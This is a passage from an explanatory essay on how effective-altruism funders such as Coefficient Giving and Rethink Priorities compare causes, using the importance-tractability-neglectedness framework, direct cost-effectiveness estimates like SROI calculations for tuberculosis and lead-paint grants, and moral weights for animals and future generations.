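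But it is easy to be wrong about which solutions are neglected. The post about neglected solutions also named rainforest protection, which it said only a few organisations were working on. A commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions like this. Another warned that if a crowded field has ignored a solution, there may be a good reason, and gave the example of a start-up that used an unusual kind of molecule in medical tests. Almost no other companies used that molecule, but a great many sold medical tests.

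Readers also disagreed about whether the choice of problem or solution matters more. One noted that global health receives a lot of money while particular treatments, such as bed nets, do not. Another cited rough figures, attributed to GiveWell and others, that giving cash to very poor people does about 100 times as much good as spending it in a rich country, and that bed nets do at least 1,000 times as much. On those figures, choosing to help the global poor gains a factor of 100, and choosing bed nets over cash gains at least another factor of ten. A third reader objected that it is odd to call the global poor neglected when official aid amounts to nearly $200 billion a year. The figures support choosing a cause before a solution in this case, but looking for causes with small budgets might never have led to global poverty.

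Thinking about whole problems also helps people prepare over the long term. A commenter defending 80,000 Hours' approach described causes as clusters of solutions that need similar knowledge and contacts. Someone can spend ten or twenty years preparing for a cause, but the best solution will probably change in that time. A donor can more easily choose a narrow target because money is quicker to redirect than expertise.

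### Do direct estimates avoid these mistakes?

Vaintrob thinks the framework works well for quick comparisons of narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes. Doctors count deaths from both in much the same way, and we can picture what solving either would involve. For other comparisons, Vaintrob advises putting less weight on the result and checking it with a very different kind of estimate, such as the cost and likely effects of a particular project.

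Enlarging the boundary of the vaccination problem doesn't change a direct cost-effectiveness estimate, because another $1,000 still vaccinates ten people. The estimate also avoids the mismatch that arises when importance is measured broadly and spending narrowly, because it uses neither figure.

Direct estimates still mislead when returns rise with spending. For the invented campaign, a direct estimate puts the value of the next million dollars at zero, even though a donor with $4 million should fund the campaign. The assessor has to estimate the value of the whole project instead, and whether someone else would pay for it. That again means studying other funders, but only those who might support that project.

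Problem boundaries also matter when someone uses direct estimates to rank causes, because they must decide which interventions represent each cause. One reader of Vaintrob's guide, who prefers direct estimates, suggested choosing interventions that are typical, that receive much of the money, or that might be the most cost-effective. These criteria can lead to completely different answers. For diabetes, most of the money goes to treating patients, while Tan's estimate for campaigns against sugary drinks made the disease look far more promising than malaria.

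Judging each cause by its best intervention also favors broadly defined causes, because adding interventions can raise the best estimate but never lower it. If an assessor merges malaria and diabetes into a single cause, that cause is judged by the estimate for soda taxes, and malaria looks like a better cause even though nothing about it has changed. A broad cause also gives assessors more chances to find an estimate that is high only because it contains a mistake. Merging the causes does no harm to a donor who funds the soda-tax campaign itself, if the estimate is sound, but it could mislead someone who takes the ranking as a reason to spend ten years learning about malaria.

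Vaintrob sketched a compromise for technical AI safety research aimed at preventing catastrophes. Doubling the field might mean adding about 400 full-time staff with skills similar to those of the existing staff, along with the institutions to support them. An assessor could estimate the value of what the field achieved last year and perhaps halve it to allow for diminishing returns. The answer still depends on who counts as part of the field, but widening the definition changes both the cost of doubling it and the achievements to be valued.

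## How is a direct estimate made?

Coefficient Giving has published its method for estimating the value of a grant, along with several worked examples. Its staff use the method mostly for grants in what it calls global health and wellbeing. They call each estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation, or BOTEC, although many contain dozens of assumptions. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, gives the basic formula:

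SROI = benefits per year × years of benefits × chance of success ÷ cost

SROI stands for social return on investment, the estimated value of a grant's benefits divided by its cost. In 2025, staff generally looked for an SROI of about 2,000 or more. That is far higher than the return on any ordinary investment, but the two aren't comparable because staff measure benefits in an unusual unit.

### One unit for income and health

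The unit is the good done by giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, roughly the average income in rich countries. Staff used to call it an Open Phil dollar and now call it a Coefficient Giving dollar, or $CG. When a grant raises someone's income for a year, they value the gain as

value in $CG = 50,000 × ln((income + gain) ÷ income)

If the person's income doubles, the fraction is 2. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so the gain is worth about $CG 35,000, whether the person started on $500 or $50,000. But doubling the lower income takes only $500, so each of those dollars is worth about $CG 69 on average. This is why grants that help very poor people can have such high returns.

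The formula is convenient because staff only need to estimate the percentage by which a grant raises incomes, not what people earned before. Some evidence also supports it. Hickman cites Kahneman and Deaton, who found that a measure of people's self-reported wellbeing rises roughly in line with the logarithm of their income.

To add health to the same scale, staff need to know how much income people would give up for another year of healthy life. In most studies, this is between six months' and ten years' income. The funder chose a figure within that range and values a healthy year as much as doubling someone's income for three years. That makes a healthy year worth three times $CG 35,000, or about $CG 105,000, which the funder rounds to $CG 100,000.

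The value chosen for a healthy year matters a lot when a health grant competes with an income grant. Coefficient Giving says the studies imply anything from $25,000 to $500,000 at the $50,000 reference income. Using the lowest figure would cut the SROI of a pure health grant to a quarter, and using the highest would multiply it by five. Neither would change the order of two grants that both save healthy years.

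### Years, chances and costs

Staff estimate how many years of benefit to count in one of two ways. If the benefit is likely to fade, they estimate its persistence, or how long it will last. For example, a new policy might survive only until the next election. A new vaccine could be useful indefinitely, but someone else would probably have developed it eventually, so staff instead estimate the speed-up, which is how much sooner people will have the vaccine because of the grant. The default speed-up is five years.

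Staff often base their estimate of the chance of success on past results. About half of the drugs in Phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people, go on to Phase 2, so staff start from 50% and adjust for the particular drug. The cost is usually the size of the grant, but it can be much more if the project needs further money to succeed.

One example in Open Philanthropy's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) is a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an additional treatment for tuberculosis. The calculation went like this:

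1. About 5.5 million people would be receiving treatment for ordinary, drug-susceptible tuberculosis by the time the final trial ended, and 60% of them would take atorvastatin if it worked.
2. About 6% of patients die despite treatment. The drug might reduce that by a tenth, which would prevent around 19,900 deaths a year.
3. Each death costs about 27 healthy years, so the drug would save 539,500 healthy years annually, worth $CG 54 billion.
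4. The grant would bring the drug into use one year sooner, so staff counted one year of benefits.
5. The remaining trials had a 40% chance of success.
6. The trial would cost $320,000, but later trials and the work of introducing the drug would bring the total to about $7 million.

Multiplying $CG 54 billion by 40% and dividing by $7 million gives an SROI of about 3,000. If staff had divided by the $320,000 cost of the trial alone, they would have got more than 67,000, counting all the benefits but leaving out most of the costs.

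### A scanner for lead paint

A second grant went to an organisation developing a standard way to test paint for lead with a handheld X-ray scanner. Existing tests need laboratories and skilled staff. If the new method proved accurate enough to publish, regulators could use it to find illegal paint and get it off the market.

The calculation begins with all the harm that lead does in low- and middle-income countries. The funder values the harm from each microgram of lead per decilitre of blood at $CG 3,900 per child, based on how lead affects health and income later in life. With 117 million babies born each year and an average level of 5 micrograms, the total is about $CG 2.3 trillion for each year's births. The rest of the calculation estimates how much of this harm the grant would prevent. The ranges show what the person investigating the grant considered plausible.

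| Step | Best guess | Plausible range | Value so far ($CG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from lead, per year of births | – | – | 2.28 trillion |
| Share of lead exposure that comes from paint | 5% | 5–20% | 114 billion |
| Share of the burden in countries that adopt the method | 20% | 10–40% | 22.8 billion |
| Reduction in leaded paint there | 32% | 13–66% | 7.3 billion |
| Chance that the method is validated | 50% | 40–75% | 3.65 billion |
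| Credit due to developing the method | 10% | 5–20% | 365 million |
| Years by which the grant speeds it up | 8 | none given | 2.9 billion |
| Funder's share of the credit for development | 80% | none given | 2.3 billion |

The 32% combines two guesses. Licensed manufacturers account for 60% of the leaded paint problem, and testing might reduce their part of it by a fifth. Small, informal producers account for the other 40%, and testing might halve their part. The low end of the 13–66% range combines the lowest value for each guess, and the high end combines the highest.

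Multiplying the percentages from paint's share to the chance of validation gives an expected reduction in the lead burden of 0.16%. After the adjustments for credit and speed-up, the benefit is $CG 2.3 billion. The project cost about $350,000, so its SROI was around 6,500, more than three times the bar.

Coefficient Giving also describes the benefit as about 23,000 years of healthy life, which is $CG 2.3 billion divided by 100,000. This figure is better read as an equivalent value than as a forecast of people's health, because part of the benefit is the extra income that children will earn as adults.

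Open Philanthropy notes that the SROI stays above 2,000 if any one of its best guesses is replaced by the pessimistic end of its range, but several guesses could be too high at once. Suppose that countries with only 10% of the burden adopt the method, and that developing it deserves only 5% of the credit. Both figures are half the best guess and within the plausible ranges. The SROI then falls to a quarter of 6,500, or about 1,625, which is below the bar at the time. It would pass today, because Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) lowered the bar to about 1,000, or one healthy year per $100.

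The eight-year speed-up needs more scrutiny than it got, since the published calculation gives no range for it. Open Philanthropy says that most of its research and development estimates assume a speed-up of two to seven years. With nothing else changed, a two-year speed-up would reduce the SROI to about 1,625.

The estimate could also be much too low. The best guess for paint's share of lead exposure, 5%, is at the bottom of its range. Setting every input to the low end of its range gives an SROI of about 530, while setting every input to the high end gives more than 300,000. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the spread shows that 6,500 is a very imprecise measure of how good the grant was. The figure is more useful for deciding whether to make the grant and which guesses to investigate first.

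This estimate partly follows the ITN framework. It multiplies the size of the whole problem (Halstead's importance) by the share that the grant would solve (Halstead's tractability), but it doesn't use total spending on reducing lead exposure. The tuberculosis estimate is further from the framework because it counts only the patients the drug might help.

### Estimating a whole cause

A funder choosing between causes needs an estimate for a whole field of work. The economist Lant Pritchett offers a shortcut in *Alleviating Global Poverty* (2018), which compares research on economic growth with the Graduation approach, an anti-poverty programme that gives poor households assets they can use to earn a living. Averaged over five countries, the programme produced $1,720 of benefits for each $1,000 spent.

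For economics, Pritchett doubles the American Economic Association's 20,000 members to cover the rest of the world. At $150,000 each, these 40,000 economists would cost $6 billion a year, or $300 billion over the 50 years from 1960 to 2010. Pritchett then supposes that their only achievement in that time was to be "even a modest part of the many factors" that persuaded China's leaders to change their economic strategy. Pritchett estimates that the faster growth that followed added $14 trillion in output.

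That is about 47 times the cost of the economists. The economists would therefore have matched the anti-poverty programme if they deserved just under 4% of the credit for China's growth, or raised the chance of the change by just under four percentage points. This comparison can be made without estimating how much good unlimited economic growth would do, which would be hard, or judging whether economics is neglected.

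But 47 is an average return over half a century, and the marginal return may be much lower. If returns to economics have been logarithmic since the first $1 billion, the last dollar achieved less than a fifth as much as the average one. An extra dollar for economics would then match the programme only if economists deserved at least about 21% of the credit for China. Pritchett's figures can't show whether returns followed that curve.

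The share of the credit given to economists is also an assumption. Pritchett thinks they played some part but gives no evidence for a particular percentage. China's leaders might have changed course anyway after seeing how much richer some of their neighbours had become. Choosing the most spectacular success also makes research look better than it would have looked in advance. Pritchett also lists growth slowdowns that together lost more than $15 trillion, including Brazil's after 1980 and Iran's after 1976. Pritchett sees them as an argument for more research, since better advice might have prevented some of them. But if economists share the credit for China, they may also share the blame for countries where their advice was bad, which the calculation leaves out.

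Finally, Pritchett counts a dollar of output the same no matter who gets it. In Coefficient Giving's unit, a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone ten times poorer. The programme would look better by that measure if the households it helps are much poorer than the people who gained from China's growth.

Pritchett's conclusion could still be right, because a return of 47 leaves plenty of room for error. I expect some research on growth would easily beat the programme, and the estimate is a good reason to look for it. But the estimate doesn't reliably show how much better the next grant would be.

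The estimated value of a cause can also depend on whose lives are counted. *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) estimates the value of preventing asteroid impacts large enough to wipe out humanity, and counts all the people who would never be born after such an impact. On this estimate, a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids would cost about $2.50 per year of life saved, far less than almost anything in global health.

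*How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) updated this work by looking at the $600 million already spent on finding asteroids. Before anyone had searched, the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide would hit Earth in the next century was about 1 in 5,000. Such an impact might kill 1.9 billion people, and Newberry assumes a 5% chance that early warning would prevent the deaths. Multiplying these gives an expected 19,000 lives saved, or about $31,600 per life. That is roughly nine times Newberry's figure of $3,500 for saving a life through the best traditional charities.

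The result changes greatly if it includes future generations. Newberry considers asteroids at least 10 kilometres wide, which are much rarer, and assumes that an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction. If humanity's future is confined to Earth, detection costs about $18,000 per life saved. If people spread through the Solar System, detecting the same asteroids with the same telescopes saves around 500 million lives per dollar.

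Newberry's figures also show how much average and marginal returns can differ. Astronomers have now tracked over 95% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide, so much less risk remains. Newberry estimates that finding the rest would cost $1.2 billion, or about $75,000 per life saved, again ignoring future generations. But this figure assumes that a warning would certainly help. Newberry's estimate for past spending put that chance at 5%, and doing the same here raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life saved.

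### What would have happened anyway?

Neglectedness comes back into a direct estimate when the assessor judges what other people would have done.

The clearest case is the speed-up, which Hickman advises staff to set below five years in active fields, where someone else would probably solve the problem soon, and above five in neglected ones. More than a year after making the tuberculosis grant, Open Philanthropy thought the chance of success should have been 30% instead of 40%, and that widespread use of the drug might take 18 years instead of 8. Both changes lower the estimate. But staff also raised the speed-up from one year to three, partly because the researcher had few other sources of funding. If tuberculosis cases fall by 2% a year during the longer wait, the SROI still rises from about 3,000 to about 5,500, because the larger speed-up outweighs the other two changes.

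Staff also adjust for counterfactual giving, meaning what donors would have given without the grant. One grantee raised about $800,000 for GiveWell's top charities while spending about $300,000. A survey suggested that 15% of the money came from donors who already knew about effective giving, so staff removed that share. This left $2.27 raised for every dollar spent, just above the bar of $2 for this kind of grant. The grantee would have missed the bar if staff had removed more than a quarter of the money.

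Sharing credit is a different adjustment, which accounts for other people who contributed to a success, whether or not they would have acted alone. For the lead scanner, staff left 90% of the credit to others, including the regulators who would use the method and the advocates who would push for it. They made a similar adjustment for a group that campaigns for chickens, which had influenced companies with 34 million birds in their supply chains at any time. Staff gave the group 80% of the credit for national victories and 10% for global ones, then allowed for the work of making companies keep their promises, which reduced the number to 5.4 million.

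When several funders pay for one project, Hickman suggests dividing the credit in proportion to what each one paid. Suppose two funders each give $2,500 to a project that does $CG 10 million of good and needs both gifts. Each could truthfully say that nothing would have happened without its money, and so claim a return of 4,000. But the project cost $5,000 in total, so its return was only 2,000. Under Hickman's method, each funder gets credit for half the good, which gives each a return of 2,000 too.

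Dividing the credit can still mislead one of the funders. If the second funder would have paid the full $5,000, the first funder's gift added nothing to the project and only freed $2,500 for the second to spend elsewhere. Yet the first funder's share of the credit is $CG 5 million. Whoever divides the credit therefore also has to ask what the other funder would have done.

Pritchett addresses the same question by estimating the return on a single gift. The Ford Foundation helped to fund an Indian think tank, ICRIER, about a decade before India's growth accelerated. Pritchett values the extra growth at $3.6 trillion and supposes, without knowing the real amount, that the foundation gave $36 million. On optimistic assumptions, the gift raised the chance of having an effective think tank by 50 percentage points, and the think tank raised the chance of better policies by 10. The expected return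 is then 5,000 times the gift. On pessimistic assumptions, someone else would almost certainly have funded the think tank, so the figures fall to 10 and 1 percentage points, and the expected return falls to 100 times the gift. Dividing both of these lower figures by ten would make the expected return equal to the gift. Nobody can observe either probability, so the case for the gift depends on how low a reasonable estimate of each could be.

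Judgments about neglectedness usually change a direct estimate much less than they change an ITN score. If one cause has a hundredth of another's budget, it is a hundred times more neglected in the three-factor formula. In a direct estimate, raising the speed-up from two years to seven multiplies the SROI by only 3.5. Any further advantage of working in a neglected field has to appear elsewhere in the estimate, such as in an unusually low project cost. The scanner grant may be an example, since $350,000 would rarely pay for most of the development of a new testing method in a field where many funders were already looking for such a method.

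## Can one estimate compare people, animals and future generations?

A direct estimate can rank a malaria programme against a campaign for hens only if it measures both in the same unit. Coefficient Giving's unit combines health with income, using studies of what people would give up for a longer life. Nobody can run such a study on hens or on people who haven't been born, so someone has to choose their moral weight, a number for how much one kind of benefit or beneficiary counts against another. Evidence helps with part of this choice, such as whether shrimp can feel pain, but no experiment can show how much a hen's pain matters compared with a person's.

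### Three rankings from the same facts

Consider three ways to spend money:

- Malaria prevention saves a life for $3,000. At sixty healthy years per life, each year costs $50.
- Campaigns to free hens from cages help about ten hens per dollar, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*. Suppose each hen benefits for one year, and the improvement is worth a tenth of a year of full health to the hen.
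- An invented project spends $10 million and lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. Extinction would cost today's eight billion people about 40 years each, so the project saves 32,000 years on average.

The table shows the cost of one healthy human year, or its equivalent.

| Moral assumptions | Malaria | Hens | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hen's year counts for 0.3 of a person's, and future people don't count | $50 | $3.33 | $313 |
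| A hen's year counts for 0.002, and future people don't count | $50 | $500 | $313 |
| A hen's year counts for 0.002, and the next thousand years of people count fully | $50 | $500 | $12.50 |

A different project ranks first in each row, although the facts about nets, cages and extinction stay the same. The hen and malaria projects rank equally when a hen's year counts for a fiftieth of a person's. The last row assumes that humanity would otherwise survive for a thousand years with a population of eight billion. If the years of future people counted for only a tenth as much, the extinction project would cost about $92 per year and malaria would rank first again.

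### Rethink Priorities' first model

In November 2023, Rethink Priorities presented a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that lets people enter their own assumptions. It gives results in DALYs averted, or their equivalent, per $1,000. It takes its figures for health charities from sources such as GiveWell and adds a range around each. For farmed animals, users enter the number of animals, the share a project would help, the size of the improvement and the cost. The model then scales the benefit by the chance that the species is sentient and by its capacity for welfare compared with people's. For extinction risk, users also enter how dangerous each future period will be and how fast people might settle other star systems.

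Users enter ranges instead of single numbers. The program draws a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this 150,000 times. In each run, it also randomly determines whether the project succeeds. If a project has a 30% chance of failing, about 30% of the runs show no benefit. A simpler estimate would cut the benefit by 30%, which gives the same average but doesn't show users how often the money would be wasted. Some runs show harm, because an attempt to prevent a catastrophe might cause one.

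With inputs that Rethink Priorities found plausible, work on extinction risk had the highest expected value in the long term, and the best animal projects did much better than the best health projects. But when the future could be long, 150,000 runs were far too few to measure the value of the extinction work. The average swung between positive and negative and stabilized only after billions of runs. If a project prevents extinction in one out of a million runs, for example, there is an 86% chance that 150,000 runs will include no such case, while a single run in which the project backfires could outweigh all the others.

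The model also draws most inputs independently, and Rethink Priorities warns that a correlation between inputs could reverse a result. For example, if projects are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would spread fastest, work on extinction risk might do enormous harm on average.

In the comments on *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, readers disputed the default inputs. One thought the defaults undervalued the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰ relative to the short-term benefits of health and animal work. Another noticed that a project on natural disasters scored about as well as two on AI, even though natural disasters seem very unlikely to cause extinction. The developers answered that much of the disaster project's value came from preventing smaller catastrophes. They also told readers to put "very little trust" in the defaults, because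 the team had struggled to agree on them. The 2023 results are therefore better evidence about which assumptions matter than about which cause is best.

### What a dislike of risk does to the order

Even with fixed moral weights, a donor may not want the option with the highest expected value. In an example from Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), one option has a 99% chance of saving 10 people and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option saves more people on average (12 rather than 9.9) but has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

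People can dislike risk in different ways. Someone who most wants to avoid the worst states of the world has a reason to work on preventing extinction, even if the attempt will probably fail, whereas wanting most to make a difference is a reason to choose work that almost certainly helps. People may also distrust any gamble whose odds are unknown.

The report applied these attitudes to malaria nets, cage-free campaigns, shrimp welfare and projects to reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent loss). On expected value alone, the existential-risk projects were roughly 5 to 100 times as cost-effective as the next best option if their effects lasted 10,000 to 100,000 years. If the effects lasted only 100 to 1,000 years, the projects were about as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns.

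Even a slight wish to be sure of making a difference left the riskier existential-risk project worse than doing nothing. Suppose a donor would rather save 10 people for certain than gamble on saving 1,000, unless the gamble has at least a 3% chance of success. A donor maximizing expected value would need only a 1% chance. According to the report, the first donor shouldn't fund any of the existential-risk projects assessed there. One simple formula that fits this donor's preference raises each probability to the power of 1.31, so that 3% counts as 1%. A one-in-a-million chance then counts as about one in 75 million, and a project that depends on it loses almost 99% of its value.

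Cage-free campaigns fared much better, doing more than ten times as much good as malaria nets under nearly every attitude to risk. But this result relies on moral weights based roughly on Rethink Priorities' research, and a much lower weight for hens could reverse it. It also leaves out side effects. One reader estimated that the campaigns affect the welfare of soil ants and termites much more than that of hens, and couldn't tell whether the effect was good or bad. Rethink Priorities replied that it was deeply uncertain about such effects and didn't yet include them.

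### The 2026 model and its fund

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations between causes using a newer model. It starts with estimates for existing funds working on global health, farmed animals, nuclear weapons, biosecurity and AI. The model scores each fund under 14 worldviews, which differ in moral weights, attitudes to risk and the importance of distant benefits. It then allocates an imaginary $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives more.

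The current version, described in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, separates the chance that an animal matters at all from how much it matters if it does. A hen with a 50% chance of feeling as much pain as a person has the same expected weight as a hen that certainly feels half as much. But helping the first hen is worth less under a risk-averse worldview, because it may do no good.

At launch, animal welfare received 46% of the money. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* attributes this large share to the number of animals, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophes. It also says that the split depends at least as much on beliefs as on cost-effectiveness, specifically beliefs about animals' moral weight, about risk, and about whether anyone can know the far-future effects of their actions.

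Several of the inputs are weakly supported. At launch the model cut the value of all work outside AI safety by 40%, because AI might make that work irrelevant. Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, chose the figure after informally asking several people. He said that raising it to 90% barely changed the share for animals. A reader asked whether the results change if benefits more than 500 years away get a weight slightly above zero instead of zero. Rethink Priorities agreed that they can, but said that using many worldviews reduces the effect. It is still preparing a detailed sensitivity analysis.

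Another critic worried that the researchers' backgrounds leaned towards animals and catastrophic risks, which could influence many small judgments. Davis disputed this description of the team and asked the critic to point out specific errors, since the inputs are public. Publishing the inputs makes errors easier to find, but both agreed that no other group is building a comparable model to check this one against.

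A reader found an error in the estimate for hens, whose range should have been 3.6 to 29 hens per dollar instead of 3.6 to 22. The same exchange revealed a bigger weakness in the estimate, its reliance on averages of past spending. Rethink Priorities gave equal weight to a figure from Animal Charity Evaluators and one from the charity running the campaigns, but cut only the charity's figure, by 70%, to allow for falling returns. The moral weights affect the comparison much more than these problems do. Even if the true number were five hens per dollar instead of ten, the winner would stay the same in every row of the table above.

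### Plant's review of Open Philanthropy

Estimates that involve only people also depend on moral choices. In *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework*, Plant (2022) argued that Open Philanthropy implicitly relied on opposing theories of wellbeing when it compared health with income. It justified its formula for income partly by how satisfied people say they are, but it valued health by what people would pay for it. These measures can differ because people don't always choose what makes them happiest.

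The value of saving a life also depends on the neutral point, the level of life satisfaction at which living is no better than not living. Plant cites a survey in Kenya that found average satisfaction of 2.3 out of 10. If the neutral point is 0, sixty years at that level are worth 138 points. Respondents in one unpublished British study put the neutral point at 2, which would reduce the total to 18. If it is above 2.3, saving the life would do harm by this measure. Another dispute is whether death is worse for a baby, who loses more years, or for an adult, who has stronger psychological ties to their own future. Plant estimates that switching from one view to the other could change the value of saving lives, relative to improving them, by a factor of five or more.

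Plant recommended that Open Philanthropy state its position on these questions and fund more worldviews, including one that measures all benefits by how happy and satisfied people say they are. He thought this could make mental health a higher priority.

Open Philanthropy welcomed the criticism but disagreed about its implications. It thought the neutral point was low, so it expected Plant's arguments to favour more of its existing work on saving children's lives and opposing factory farming. It also thought that adding worldviews had significant drawbacks, and had calculated that choosing the wrong moral weight usually sacrifices only 2–5% of the good it could do. Plant replied that the loss could be that small only if Open Philanthropy had already ruled out many of the disputed moral views.

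He is right that the figure can't apply to every moral choice. If the first row of the table is correct, but a donor gives hens a weight of 0.002 and pays for malaria prevention, the donor loses more than 90% of the good the money could have done.

### Dividing money between worldviews

Coefficient Giving divides its money between worldviews when its common unit can't settle a moral disagreement. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed separate "buckets" of money for worldviews that disagree about which beings matter, how much animals count and how to compare present with future wellbeing. The size of each bucket would depend partly on how plausible the worldview is and how much is at stake if it is true.

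Averaging estimates across worldviews can let an unlikely worldview determine how the whole budget is spent. Suppose a funder has 99% confidence in a worldview on which malaria nets do one unit of good per dollar and preventing extinction does none, and 1% confidence in another on which nets do one unit and preventing extinction does 1,000. On average, preventing extinction does 10 units per dollar and nets do one, so the whole budget goes to preventing extinction. If the funder instead split the budget between the worldviews in proportion to its confidence in each, preventing extinction would get 1%.

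Strict division can waste unusual opportunities, so the funder also has a principle about outliers. If an opportunity would do an exceptional amount of good under one plausible worldview, and taking it would mean only a modest and ordinary loss under another, the funder should take it. By the table's figures, moving $1 million from malaria to hens gains 280,000 healthy years if a hen's year counts for 0.3, and loses 18,000 if it counts for 0.002. The principle would favour moving the money if such a large gain is rare and $1 million is a small part of the malaria budget. It has no exact threshold for "exceptional" or "modest", so the funder still has to use judgment.

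Deciding how large each bucket should be also means comparing causes. Davis argues in *The single-factor trap in philanthropy* that funders who refuse to compare causes still do so whenever they choose one over another, but without examining their assumptions. Almost everyone would rather spare millions of farmed animals a lifetime of suffering than give the world's richest people a moment of beauty, so such comparisons must be possible.

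Few researchers work on them, however. *Doing Prioritization Better*, a 2025 post by a Rethink Priorities team, estimated how ten organisations divided their prioritisation staff. About 89% of the work compared options within a cause, 9% compared whole causes, and 2% compared particular interventions across causes. Most of the organisations worked within three broad areas: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks. The counts depend on how the team classified people. It counted all of 80,000 Hours' researchers as working within a cause because the organisation had decided to focus on AI, though that decision had itself required comparing causes. A commenter added that GiveWell quickly compared causes before settling on global poverty. A brief comparison between causes can guide years of detailed work within one, so the imbalance doesn't prove that the movement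 uses its researchers badly.

### Do the three criteria avoid the moral question?

The ITN framework needs moral weights too. *The Ethics of Effectiveness* points out that a cause's importance depends on the value people place on it. 80,000 Hours' table for scale uses healthy years, so anyone scoring factory farming must first decide how many human years a hen's year is worth. Lowering the weight from 0.3 to 0.002 cuts the score by more than four points, a larger gap than 80,000 Hours needs to be reasonably confident that one problem beats another. The weight doesn't change the budget or the share of the problem that doubling the budget would solve, so moral disagreement about it affects only the importance score.

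An explicit weight for hens can make disagreement about how much they matter easier to find, if the assessor publishes it. Someone who simply rates factory farming as "highly important" has also made a judgment about hens, but readers can't tell what it was or test a different one. Direct estimates can hide the same judgment. An estimate that counts only DALYs, which measure human health, gives hens a weight of zero even if nobody involved considered the question.

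## How has Coefficient Giving changed its use of the criteria?

Coefficient Giving first chose causes using a checklist and now works in two stages. Its staff use the three criteria to choose which problems to study, then use estimated returns to help them decide which funds to open and which grants to make. This describes its work on global health much better than its work on AI, which now receives as much money as its largest health commitment.

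### Two stages

In 2015 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, chose causes from a list of ratings. Its staff still begin with a quick study of each cause, and have looked into hundreds since 2012, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms. If a cause looks promising, someone reviews the research in full, outlines a strategy and sometimes makes a few exploratory grants. Coefficient Giving opens a fund only if this work turns up enough grant opportunities above its bar and it can find the right person to lead the fund.

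By 2024 Open Philanthropy saw the criteria as useful when a direct estimate would be too hard to make or too likely to be wrong. This is mostly the case early on, when staff don't yet know what anyone could do about a problem.

The bar affects individual grants less than this suggests. Berger and Oehlsen, now the funder's chief executive and president, wrote in October 2023 that it mattered most for decisions about launching new programmes. Direct estimates therefore help Coefficient Giving to choose causes as well as grants. It had already promised programme officers about 75% of the spending planned for 2024 on its own global health and wellbeing programmes, and the officers have a lot of freedom in how they use their budgets. Berger and Oehlsen expected the leadership to consider some of the resulting grants below the bar. GiveWell comes closer to ranking every possible grant by estimated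 cost-effectiveness and funding them in order until the money runs out.

### Lead exposure, step by step

Open Philanthropy used lead exposure in 2024 to show how it applied the criteria. For importance, it used a 2019 estimate that lead causes about 900,000 deaths and the loss of 22 million DALYs a year, which put it between HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis as a cause of death. A later estimate raised the deaths to 1.57 million, and a World Bank study that counted more of the ways lead damages health estimated 5.5 million. The highest figure is about six times the lowest, even though importance is supposed to be one of the easier criteria to measure.

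For neglectedness, staff counted spending on lead exposure through channels they might also fund, excluding private investment and basic research into how lead causes harm. Dividing the total of $10–15 million a year by 22 million DALYs gives about 45 to 68 cents for each healthy year lost. Malaria and tuberculosis received roughly a hundred times more per DALY, and cancer at least a thousand times more. Data errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large, but the gaps don't show whether anyone can do much about lead.

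The best evidence on that came from Bangladesh, where people were using lead chromate to brighten turmeric. Researchers from Stanford and a Bangladeshi institute identified the problem, tested market samples and pressed suppliers to stop, and the government fined offenders. The share of contaminated samples fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021. That drop is clearer evidence than the 30% fall in blood lead levels, because Coefficient Giving doesn't say whose blood the researchers tested.

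The criteria strongly supported working on lead before anyone had finished estimating the returns. Open Philanthropy made its first lead grants in 2021 on GiveWell's recommendation, including $8 million to the charity Pure Earth. It still hadn't completed a full cost-benefit analysis in spring 2024, the year it launched the Lead Exposure Action Fund.

The fund can't use the criteria to decide whether to work on paint, spices or batteries, but direct estimates help with that choice. The estimated return of 6,500 for the paint scanner concerned one project and its chance of success. But that estimate needed a figure for paint's share of lead exposure, and Open Philanthropy admitted that it didn't reliably know how much each source contributes.

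The fund has also made lead less neglected by putting $42 million into the problem in its first year. If other donors kept giving as before, total spending rose to $52–57 million, four or five times its earlier level. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar would do about a fifth to a quarter as much good as before. Lead would still receive only about $2.50 per DALY, compared with roughly $45 for malaria.

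### More weight on importance

Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has come to put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability. It still prefers neglected causes, because the first dollars into an empty field can go especially far, but it doesn't require a cause to be neglected. It thinks that specialists can find underfunded work inside a crowded field, and that work on very large problems can do more good than the easiest opportunities in smaller ones. GiveWell Labs had already made an exception for malaria in 2013, so the change in how the funder treats neglectedness partly makes its existing practice explicit.

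Coefficient Giving trusts tractability less because its staff can't predict it well over several years. A problem that seems hopeless in the second year may look quite different by the fifth. Open Philanthropy said in 2024 that tractability was usually the hardest criterion to assess, and that many causes fell into a vague middle range. That fits its 2015 ratings, where it described the tractability of most causes as uncertain.

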